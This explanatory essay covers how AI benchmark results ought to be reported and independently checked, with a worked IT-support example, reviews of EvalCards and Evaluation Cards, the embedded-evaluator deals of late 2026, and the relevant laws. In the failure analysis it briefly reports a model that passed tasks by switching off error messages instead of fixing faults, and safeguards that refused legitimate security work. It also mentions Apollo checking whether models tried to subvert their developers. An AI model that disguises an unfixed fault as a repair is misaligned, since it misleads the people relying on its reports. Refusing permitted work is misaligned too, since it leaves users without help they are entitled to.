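A company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised needs to know how often and in what way it fails, and a rank shows neither. Suppose a developer announces that its new model scores 84% on a test of 200 IT support tasks, up from 81% for the previous version. Many launch posts contain a line like this. An IT manager wants to know whether the model can repair staff laptops without a technician checking its work. She can't tell from the announcement what went wrong in the 32 failed tasks, whether the three-point gain is real, or whether the developer tested the model it sells.

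### Nine items

A report that answered her questions would need nine items, most a sentence or two long. Several appear in STREAM and Audit Cards, the checklists for dangerous-capability reports.

| Item | What the report gives | Distortion it counters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who will use the result, and for what | Scores published because they impress, whether or not anyone needs them |
| Claim and limits | What the result supports, and which broader claims it doesn't | Claims that go beyond the test, and caveats lost in retelling |
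| Model version and safeguards | The exact version, whether customers can get it, and which safeguards were on | Special versions and last-minute substitutions |
| Harness and budget | Prompts, tools, memory, token limit and cost, for every model in the comparison | Favourable conditions for one model |
| Tests and runs attempted | Everything the developer tried, including versions it rejected | Selecting results after the fact |
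| Uncertainty | An interval for each score and each difference | Luck presented as progress |
| Failures by cause | Counts that add up to the total, with examples | Averages that hide a weakness |
| Known faults in the test | Wrong answers, poor marking, leaked tasks, and who owned or saw the tasks | Training towards the test, and control by an interested party |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | A threshold fixed before the test | Explaining away a bad result |

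Stanford HAI gives policymakers three questions for checking a claim: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The guide separates criteria, which a test can measure directly, from constructs, which it can't. The share of laptop faults that a model repairs is a criterion, while "expert-level IT support" is a construct that also includes calming an annoyed user and knowing when to ask a colleague. Similarly, solving Mathematical Olympiad problems doesn't show that a model has expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

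The list of attempted tests matters because running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by luck, as can happen when a developer tries many private variants on Chatbot Arena. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one and the developer compares them on 20 separate tests. On each test, luck alone has a 2.5% chance of producing a gain whose 95% interval lies entirely above zero. The chance of at least one such gain among the 20 is about 40%. A reader who sees only that test will think the evidence is strong, even if the score is reported with an interval.

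A developer can write down the decision, the intended claim, the threshold and the known faults in the test before it has a model to test, which leaves less to do in the final week before a launch.

### Is the three-point gain real?

The new model completed 168 of the 200 tasks, or 84%. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.6 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 79% to 89%.

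Comparing the two models takes a different calculation because, as with METR's horizons, they attempted the same tasks and much of the luck cancels out. Only the tasks on which the models differed carry information about the gain. The new model completed 14 tasks that the old one had failed, and failed 8 that the old one had completed. With b tasks gained and c lost, the formula is

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

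For 14 and 8, this gives 2.3 points.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 84% | 79% to 89% |
| Old model | 81% | 76% to 86% |
| Gain, ignoring that the tasks were the same | 3 points | −4.4 to 10.4 points |
| Gain, comparing task by task | 3 points | −1.6 to 7.6 points |

Even the narrower interval includes zero. If the models were equally good, each of the 22 tasks that separated them would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time. A gain of seven points also fits the data, so this result doesn't show that the models are equal. If the true gain is three points and the models differ on the same share of tasks, the developer would need about 950 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

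*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish standard errors, paired differences and the correlations between models' scores. Repeating each task also makes scores more precise, because a model may succeed once and fail the next time. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 points, or 1–2 points when testers average over repeated answers.

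These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks came from 50 offices with four nearly identical problems each, the developer would effectively have about 50 tasks, and the interval for 84% would widen to between 74% and 94%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free program for such calculations, reports that standard errors that allow for related results can be over three times as large as those usually reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found the standard errors in typical evaluations 40–60% too small. If that applied here, the margin of five points would be between 8 and 13.

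Readers also need to know which kind of performance an interval describes. NIST's *New Report* announcement of a 2026 publication on statistical models warns that common methods conflate different kinds of performance, rely on unstated assumptions and may misjudge uncertainty. The interval from 79% to 89% estimates performance on the wider set of support problems that resemble these 200. It doesn't cover problems with a new kind of laptop or problems that only the manager's staff have.

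### Sorting the 32 failures

Imagine that a technician now reads every failed attempt.

| Cause | Failures | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The model misdiagnosed the problem | 10 | Train it on the kinds of fault it missed |
| The model ran out of tokens | 7 | Raise the limit, and report the extra cost |
| Safeguards blocked legitimate security work | 6 | Adjust the safeguards and retest |
| The test rejected a correct repair | 5 | Correct the test and rescore both models |
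| The connection failed | 4 | Run the task again |

Fewer than a third of the failures came from poor diagnosis. The manager can also see which failures would do the most harm. A technician can notice and take over when a model refuses, loses its connection or runs out of tokens, but may miss a misdiagnosis because it can look like a finished repair.

Reading only the failures would bias the correction, as it could have in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Crediting the model for the five correct repairs among them raises its score to 86.5%. So the technician also reads the 168 passes and finds six in which the model hid the problem instead of fixing it, for instance by switching off an error message. Making both corrections brings the score to 83.5%, which is close to the original. But the manager most needs to know that 16 repairs, the ten misdiagnoses and these six, looked finished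 but weren't. They make up 8% of the tasks.

The failures also help explain the small gain. The old model had completed five of the six tasks that the safeguards now blocked. Without those five losses, the new model would have gained 14 tasks and lost three, a lead of 5.5 points with an interval from 1.5 to 9.5. The developer found this pattern by searching the results, so it should adjust the safeguards and test both models on new tasks before claiming an improvement.

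### The launch line, rewritten

With some invented details about the test conditions, the developer's report could read:

> The new model completed 84% of 200 IT support tasks (95% interval 79–89%). It showed no clear improvement on the previous model, which completed 81% (difference 3 points, interval −1.6 to 7.6). The developer ran the test to decide whether customers can let the model repair laptops without a technician's review. Before testing, it decided that unfinished or wrong repairs that looked complete had to make up less than 2% of tasks. They made up 8% (4–12%), so customers should keep the review. The tasks cover common laptop faults, but not servers or conversations with users. Both models attempted each task once, with the same support software and a limit of 100,000 tokens. The new model was the version on sale, with its safeguards on. The developer chose it because it scored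 highest of three candidates for this release; the other two scored 82% and 83%. The developer ran no other support tests. The 32 failures were 10 misdiagnoses, 7 tasks that exceeded the token limit, 6 refusals of legitimate security work, 5 correct repairs that the test rejected, and 4 lost connections. Six of the 168 passes only hid the problem. Counting those six as failures and the five rejected repairs as passes gives 83.5%. The developer wrote the tasks and has never published them, and its training team has not seen them.

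The report is about 220 words long and less exciting than the launch line, but customers and the engineers responsible for the safeguards could act on it. It also gives sceptics enough detail to criticise the result. The developer wrote its own test, and part of the 84% is probably luck because the developer picked the best of three candidates.

### Definitions and statistics in 445 benchmarks

Benchmarks often lack the material for such a report. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks from six leading AI conferences. The team searched 46,114 papers by keyword, used an AI model to discard most of the 2,189 matches, and had 29 experts examine the rest to reach the final set.

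Branford and Kraft took their figures on missing definitions and evidence from this review. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. Only 16.0% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The choice of tasks was another weakness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 39% relied at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition. Competitors can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle larger numbers.

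Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist of eight recommendations for benchmark makers. Four correspond closely to items in the table above: defining the claim, reporting uncertainty, analysing errors and checking for contamination. The others are to isolate the ability in question, choose representative tasks, explain any reuse of old data and justify the test's validity. They tried the checklist on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and judged the benchmark generally valid for that kind of mathematics. It fell short mainly on contamination, error analysis and the inference from solving "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

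The percentages are less exact than they look. Only one expert coded most of the papers, and when two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covers papers that introduce benchmarks rather than launch posts. Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* described the sample as hundreds of "the most widely used tests", but Bean and colleagues selected papers by conference and keyword, not by how widely the tests were used. Computing did mention that the review excluded companies' internal tests.

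### EvalCards and Evaluation Cards

Two projects with similar names have tried to turn such advice into a standard format for results. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a one-page summary that a developer publishes with its model. They reviewed 68 papers and sorted the reporting problems into three groups: readers can't reproduce results, can't find or understand them, or can't hold anyone responsible for them.

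The card lists the languages and the kinds of input and output tested, such as text or images. For each ability, it gives the benchmark, the metric, the score and the way testers prompted the model. Safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes have their own sections. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to name a team to handle challenges to published results and set deadlines for the team's replies. That would be a useful addition to the nine items.

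To try the format, Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents. The card for OLMo 2, an open model, has a single safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets, so readers can't tell whether the model did badly on one of them. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3 mentioned training in 119 languages, but they had to look through the cited benchmarks to work out which languages Alibaba had tested. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they could not establish the metric for any of the 13 scores on the card. Google's launch post mentioned a review by its safety committee but gave no findings.

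The blank spaces are the most informative part of these cards. But the format has no fields for intervals, the number of runs, token limits or causes of failure, so a developer could fill in every field and still leave the IT manager's main questions unanswered. Dhar and colleagues also put scores in the "alternative prompting" column when they didn't know how the testers had prompted the model. A reader could easily assume the prompting method was known, so a separate "unknown" column would be clearer.

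For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed about a dozen evaluators and policy staff. Developers have seldom adopted new forms and checklists, so the team instead built software that collects existing records about models, benchmarks and test runs. By June 2026 it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

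The software traces each score to the exact part of a benchmark and the metric behind it. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH", for example, turns out to be accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-problem version, as reported by Artificial Analysis. It then computes four signals:

| Signal | What the software checks | Result in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the record gives the randomness setting and token limit, plus the harness, plan and limits for agents | 96.5% of results lacked at least one |
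| Completeness | How many of 28 documentation fields have content | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries | 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had only one source |
| Comparability | Whether scores for one model and metric differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups with scores from several organisations did |

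In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside tester had reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside testers' records contained only 16.6% of them on average.

The completeness result is much weaker evidence of poor documentation than Reuel and colleagues suggest. The median score mostly reflects how many benchmarks the team has described in its database so far. That database supplies most of the fields, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in it, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% for completeness and the others 11%.

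The comparability signal can also raise false alarms. Chance can produce a five-point difference on a small test, and the software identified only 77.4% of benchmarks correctly in a check of 200 names. One organisation reported that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and another reported 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. A flag is a good reason to check the underlying records, but it doesn't show that either score is wrong.

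Reuel and colleagues give no letter grades, pass marks or rankings, because they want to show readers what publishers left out rather than enforce one standard. A grade would also encourage what they call safetywashing, in which a developer presents thorough documentation as proof of a good test. Omitting grades only partly prevents this, because the completeness signal is itself a number between 0 and 1, and a developer could still quote "93% complete" in a launch post.

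The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, writes on its website that it treats every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". The paper is more careful about motives and allows that a publisher may not have recorded the information. The software could also have missed something the publisher did disclose, so a blank field alone is poor evidence of intent.

### Box-ticking, length and cost

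A developer can fill in any template without thinking, but some items are harder to fill with empty phrases. The failures counted under each cause have to add up to 32, and whether a threshold was set before the test is a yes-or-no question. Bean and colleagues suggest that developers explain every item they skip, which makes it easier to notice when an item was left blank without thought. Outsiders still have to check whether the answers are true.

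Length is a more serious objection for system cards, which already run to hundreds of pages, than for a report on a single result. The example covers all nine items in 220 words, and a developer can put the individual attempts in an appendix. Reuel and colleagues offer two views of the same record. Researchers see the names of the missing settings, while other readers learn from the summary that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. All the policy staff they interviewed had said they needed clear takeaways.

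Small developers can do the statistics at almost no cost. The intervals in the example need only a list of passes and failures for each model, and the free *evalci* software handles harder cases. Reading the attempts carefully takes much longer. At 15 minutes per attempt, a technician would need eight hours for the 32 failures and another 42 hours for the 168 passes. A small developer could read a random sample of the passes and say so in the report. Dhar and colleagues warn against requiring tests that demand too much computing power. Collecting information automatically spares developers the paperwork, but software can't find rejected versions or unpublished failures that a developer doesn't disclose.

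Some people will only see the headline, as METR's experience with its chart shows. The best protection is to put the most important limit in the sentence journalists are likely to copy. For example, "Completes 84% of 200 support tasks, with no clear gain on the previous model" is short enough to quote in full. A company selling the model has an obvious reason to prefer "Up from 81%", which is shorter but omits that the gain is unclear.

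### Signs of adoption

Governments have begun to recommend parts of this list. In January 2026 CAISI drafted voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, asked for comments by 31 March and said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers choosing a benchmark to suit the objective, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

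In July an international network of government AI institutes then published a best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026). It does not cover how to interpret results, how to test safeguards, or the special difficulties of testing agents. The disputes over Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol showed that guidance is needed in these areas.

There is much less evidence that developers have changed their reports. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and in June 2026 it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues' interviewees liked the tool, and one called the time it saves "huge", but the team had recruited them through its own contacts. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown their format is useful. They propose testing whether readers given short and long versions can spot unsupported claims, and measuring how much work the reports take to write.

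Of the items in a diagnostic report, sorting failures has the best evidence of an effect. GSM8K's creators published no error analysis, but other researchers later classified the mistakes that models made on it, and Bean and colleagues report that this work helped guide improvements in later models. Sorting failures also led the GDPval researchers to fix GPT-5's faulty PDFs.

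## Who runs the test, and what binds the report

The developer in the IT support example claimed that it had set its 2% limit before testing. Its customers would have to trust it, because a report can't prove when its author set a limit or that nobody on the training team saw the tasks. Outsiders can check such claims only if someone other than the developer holds the plan or the tasks, or runs the test.

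### Fixing the rules before the results

A useful pre-commitment covers the tests, the model version, the number of attempts, the scoring rules, the threshold and the decision that depends on it. CAISI did part of this when it fixed its benchmark suite before evaluating DeepSeek V4. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a fuller example from medicine, in which assessors lock the clinical scenarios, expected responses and scoring criteria before they look at any of a system's output. The applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings, and its fee doesn't depend on a favourable finding.

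Testers can publish a hash of their plan to prove its date without revealing its contents. Anthropic used this method for the software flaws Mythos had found. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes hashing a benchmark's questions and answers before a test and revealing a random selection afterwards for others to check.

Hashes have two weaknesses. If the hidden text is short, such as a single percentage, anyone can hash all the likely values and find the match, so the author should add a long random string to the text before hashing it. A developer could also publish hashes of five plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results. A public register that lists every plan a developer files would prevent this, because readers could ask what happened to the other four.

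Someone also has to act when a developer breaks its plan. Wohnig and colleagues would disqualify anyone who leaked test questions, but no one has that kind of authority over most AI developers. They can rewrite their own promises, as four leading companies did with promises to pause development.

Frequent updates make all of this harder. A system that passed its evaluation last month may behave differently today, as fathomai points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Updates also give a developer more chances to pass. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if it completes fewer than 10 of 100 attack tasks, and the model's true success rate is 12%. The model has a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the developer makes small changes that leave that rate unchanged, and tests each of five versions on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes is 72%. The plan therefore has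 to limit attempts or count all the results together.

A plan shouldn't stop testers from following up a surprising result, as long as readers can tell the planned result from later additions. METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and met this condition by identifying the one that followed its usual rule. When a model changes, developers can similarly date each amendment to the plan and give the reason for it.

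### Who keeps the questions

Wohnig and colleagues point out that when a benchmark's questions are kept private, its owner alone controls who can take it, when the tasks change and how to score them. They suggest retiring and publishing a fixed share of the questions in every round, which would let outsiders find faulty questions without exposing the rest. The drawback is that someone must constantly write new questions as hard as the old ones. Wohnig and colleagues are also promoting their own platform, PeerBench, which is so far a prototype.

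Test questions can be secret and still be selected unfairly. If two models each solve half of all tasks, and the testers keep only tasks that model A failed, model B will look better. Wohnig and colleagues make this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam. Its organisers kept questions that five chosen models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage to any model tested later.

### A simulated market for benchmarks

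*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) uses a simulation to explore what happens when benchmarks go private. The simulation has six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the companies divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The evaluator then publishes scores, the media report them, and customers, the regulator and funders react. Language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the customers and the media. Dave and colleagues also ran a version in which fixed rules govern everyone.

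Each company's model has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. A benchmark gives each ability a weight, and the score is the weighted sum plus some random error. Companies publish their best score so far, so published scores never fall. Customers choose partly by these scores, but their satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities, weighted by what they need. The main measure is

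gap = published score − satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match the benchmark

If the gap is positive, the benchmark promises more than customers get.

Making a benchmark private changes its weights in the simulation, because hidden questions rarely test exactly the same mix of abilities as public ones. Some of the credit moves from the benchmark's main ability to others. Take an invented model that scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge, and customers whose satisfaction is 55:

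| Benchmark | Weights when public | Score | Gap | Weights when private | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly reasoning | 65% reasoning, 35% knowledge | 69.5 | 14.5 | 50% each | 65 | 10 |
| Mostly knowledge | 35% reasoning, 65% knowledge | 60.5 | 5.5 | 50% each | 65 | 10 |

The private version gives a lower score on the reasoning test, but on the knowledge test it gives the model credit for an ability that the test was not mainly meant to measure.

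Dave and colleagues found both effects. When they compared a fully public set of 13 benchmarks with a fully private one, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs with language models. With fixed rules for everyone, the gap shrank on nine benchmarks and widened on four. In a control condition that kept the public weights but reported results privately, the gap on each benchmark widened in 40–70% of runs, about what chance would produce.

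Dave and colleagues stress that their simulation generates hypotheses and doesn't measure the real market. They chose the weights of the benchmarks and the customers' needs themselves, and they assumed that going private shifts the weights. Rescoring the companies' final abilities with the private weights is enough to reproduce the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. The same calculation on their starting abilities gets the direction wrong on three, so the simulation's contribution is to show how companies become strong in some abilities and weak in others.

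Different choices would have changed the results. Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs when the opening set of benchmarks included a test of professional expertise. Four of the 13 benchmarks switch between shrinking and widening when measured against safety-minded customers alone. The ten-to-three count therefore isn't an estimate of how often private tests help in practice.

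An evaluator who makes a benchmark private could check whether the hidden questions test the same abilities as the public ones. Results on FrontierMath give some reason to do so, because two OpenAI models did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch withheld than on those OpenAI had seen.

### Conditions for an independent evaluator

Holding the test questions is of limited use to an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show or depends on the developer's fees. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* launch notice describes the forum as a network of evaluation organisations working in the public interest. The forum's founders include Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio.

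According to Dave and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to models, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal of evaluators who have a conflict of interest. The European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the European Commission, endorsed AEF-1's key provisions. Evaluators wrote the conditions and would benefit from them commercially, but each condition addresses a real problem. Testers with poor access may miss a dangerous ability, and testers whose fee depends on a good result have an incentive to overlook one.

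Even when the fee has no conditions, an evaluator still depends on the developer, which can hire someone else next time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it with its founding members' money. A common fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company, but the industry could still favour lenient evaluators unless outsiders decided who received the money.

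Developers see a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's report on third-party assessments (2025) describes a process in which companies' internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards. Third parties can confirm or supplement that work "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when to involve them.

### The promises of September 2026 and what followed

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that without uniform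 rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest.

Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Unlike many nonprofit evaluators, Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it has more to gain from keeping Anthropic happy than an evaluator that does no other business with the company.

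The right to publish caused more trouble. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, on 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports and would redact only confidential information.

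Later agreements are more generous than those early positions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out Apollo's terms, which the table compares with METR's at Anthropic.

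| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators, but not to customer data, privileged legal exchanges or, normally, model architecture | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company can remove | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
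| What the evaluator can do about it | Say publicly that the cuts were excessive | Explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that models have not tried to do so during internal use. Naming the claims in advance commits Apollo to them, since readers can check whether it reports on all four. Apollo plans to publish two reports and to include in them any questions it couldn't assess.

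thezvi, while praising the choice of evaluators, argues that access to selected material falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. That criticism seems right on the published terms. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer, though it has exceptions too. Both companies can justify some redactions. A post by Canada's AI safety institute, summarised by AISI, recommends openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold dangerous biological or cyber data and details of jailbreaks.

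Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. It is therefore especially important that employees are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the researchers' explanation and said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't settle who is right, but employees who believe Balesni may tell an evaluator less.

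METR now works inside both companies, so recusal matters as well. Anthropic says it withholds model architecture because of the risk of leaks to competitors. METR has separated its embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. According to Reuters, the companies discussed a stricter rule that would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but with so few qualified evaluators, it would also make assessments slower or fewer.

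Even embedded evaluators with full access can't examine all the ways customers will use a model, though they can examine more settings than outsiders can. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR that it's very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the specific settings of a test.

### What the law makes checkable

Voluntary agreements last as long as the company wants them to. A growing number of laws require some evaluation and disclosure, mostly about severe risks.

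| Law | Main duty | What it makes checkable | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk; signatories to the code also give independent evaluators adequate access, information and time | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
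| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Anyone can compare the summary with the framework | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | Anyone can read the framework, and officials learn of incidents | From January 2027 |
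| Illinois's SB 315 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries | Whether an outside auditor found that the company had complied | Audits from January 2028 |
| US advertising law | Have evidence for factual claims, and don't mislead customers | Regulators and competitors can challenge the evidence behind an advertised score | Long established |

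The EU has the strongest powers of inspection, though most of what companies submit goes only to officials. The Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April on draft rules for how the Commission would evaluate models. The draft would let officials demand access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, along with every level of access the developer gives its own staff. The institute welcomed this because some risks don't show up when testers can only send a model questions. METR and other evaluators have made the same point from experience.

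California's law makes more information public. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. A developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately might not break any rule against false statements, so readers would still need the details STREAM lists.

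An Illinois law adds outside audits from 2028. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It also cites Carly Tryens, who complains in a piece for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute that such laws require secure and private audits but offer little guidance on how to do them. She favours secure computing environments where auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it away.

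In the United States, ordinary advertising law covers the benchmark scores in launch posts, which are not the main subject of any of these frontier-model laws. Under the advertising rules, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, an advertiser who claims that tests prove something needs tests that do prove it. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive if doing so is likely to mislead buyers about something that matters to them. Competitors can sue over false advertising too, so a rival could in principle challenge a comparison between models tested on different harnesses. It would have to show that the difference misled customers, and a footnote disclosing the set-up would help the defence.

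The frontier-model laws are too recent to have been enforced much, but the FTC has already acted on an AI accuracy claim. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado for advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found only 53% accuracy on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. A gap that wide is easier to prove than most problems with frontier models, where the score is usually accurate and the dispute is over what it means. Tom's Guide reports that the FTC has since opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, though that doesn't establish that any of them misled customers.

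### Are evaluations standards?

Laws that rely on evaluations also raise the question of who decides what counts as passing. Abdu and Jacobs object to calling AI evaluations "standards". A technical standard, as NIST uses the term, is a procedure that experts in a field have agreed on and a recognised body has usually approved. In other industries, evaluators test whether a product meets an existing standard. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies reverse this order by writing the evaluations themselves and then presenting the results as if they had the authority of standards. This moves decisions about privacy, child safety or elections from public institutions and subject specialists to AI experts. Companies can also choose the tests that suit them, because there is little agreement about which tests are appropriate.

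Abdu and Jacobs cite as an example testimony in which Amodei told US senators that testing for AI was much less developed than testing for cars and aircraft. They interpret this as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, Amodei asks for funding so that a testing and auditing regime will work, which is compatible with regulating soon, so the example is weaker than their general argument.

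The usual reply is that the people who know how to test frontier models, and the models themselves, are mostly inside the companies. Abdu and Jacobs acknowledge that many technical experts work in industry and that traditional standards have often served private interests. Around the 1980s, small groups of companies began setting standards among themselves to avoid slow consultation, and large companies have promoted complicated standards that are expensive for their competitors to meet. A three-year consultation would also be of little use for testing a model that its developer will replace in six months.

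That reply justifies giving companies a large part in designing and running tests, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk the public should accept. A developer may know best how to measure how often its model misses a dangerous drug interaction, but patients, doctors and health regulators have a better claim to decide how often is too often. Companies can also give outside evaluators access, as METR's desks at Anthropic show. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to agree on standards before anyone builds the evaluations, through procedures that represent the public and the people a system affects. A public body could set the limit on harm and leave the test questions to evaluators, who can replace the questions as new models are released.
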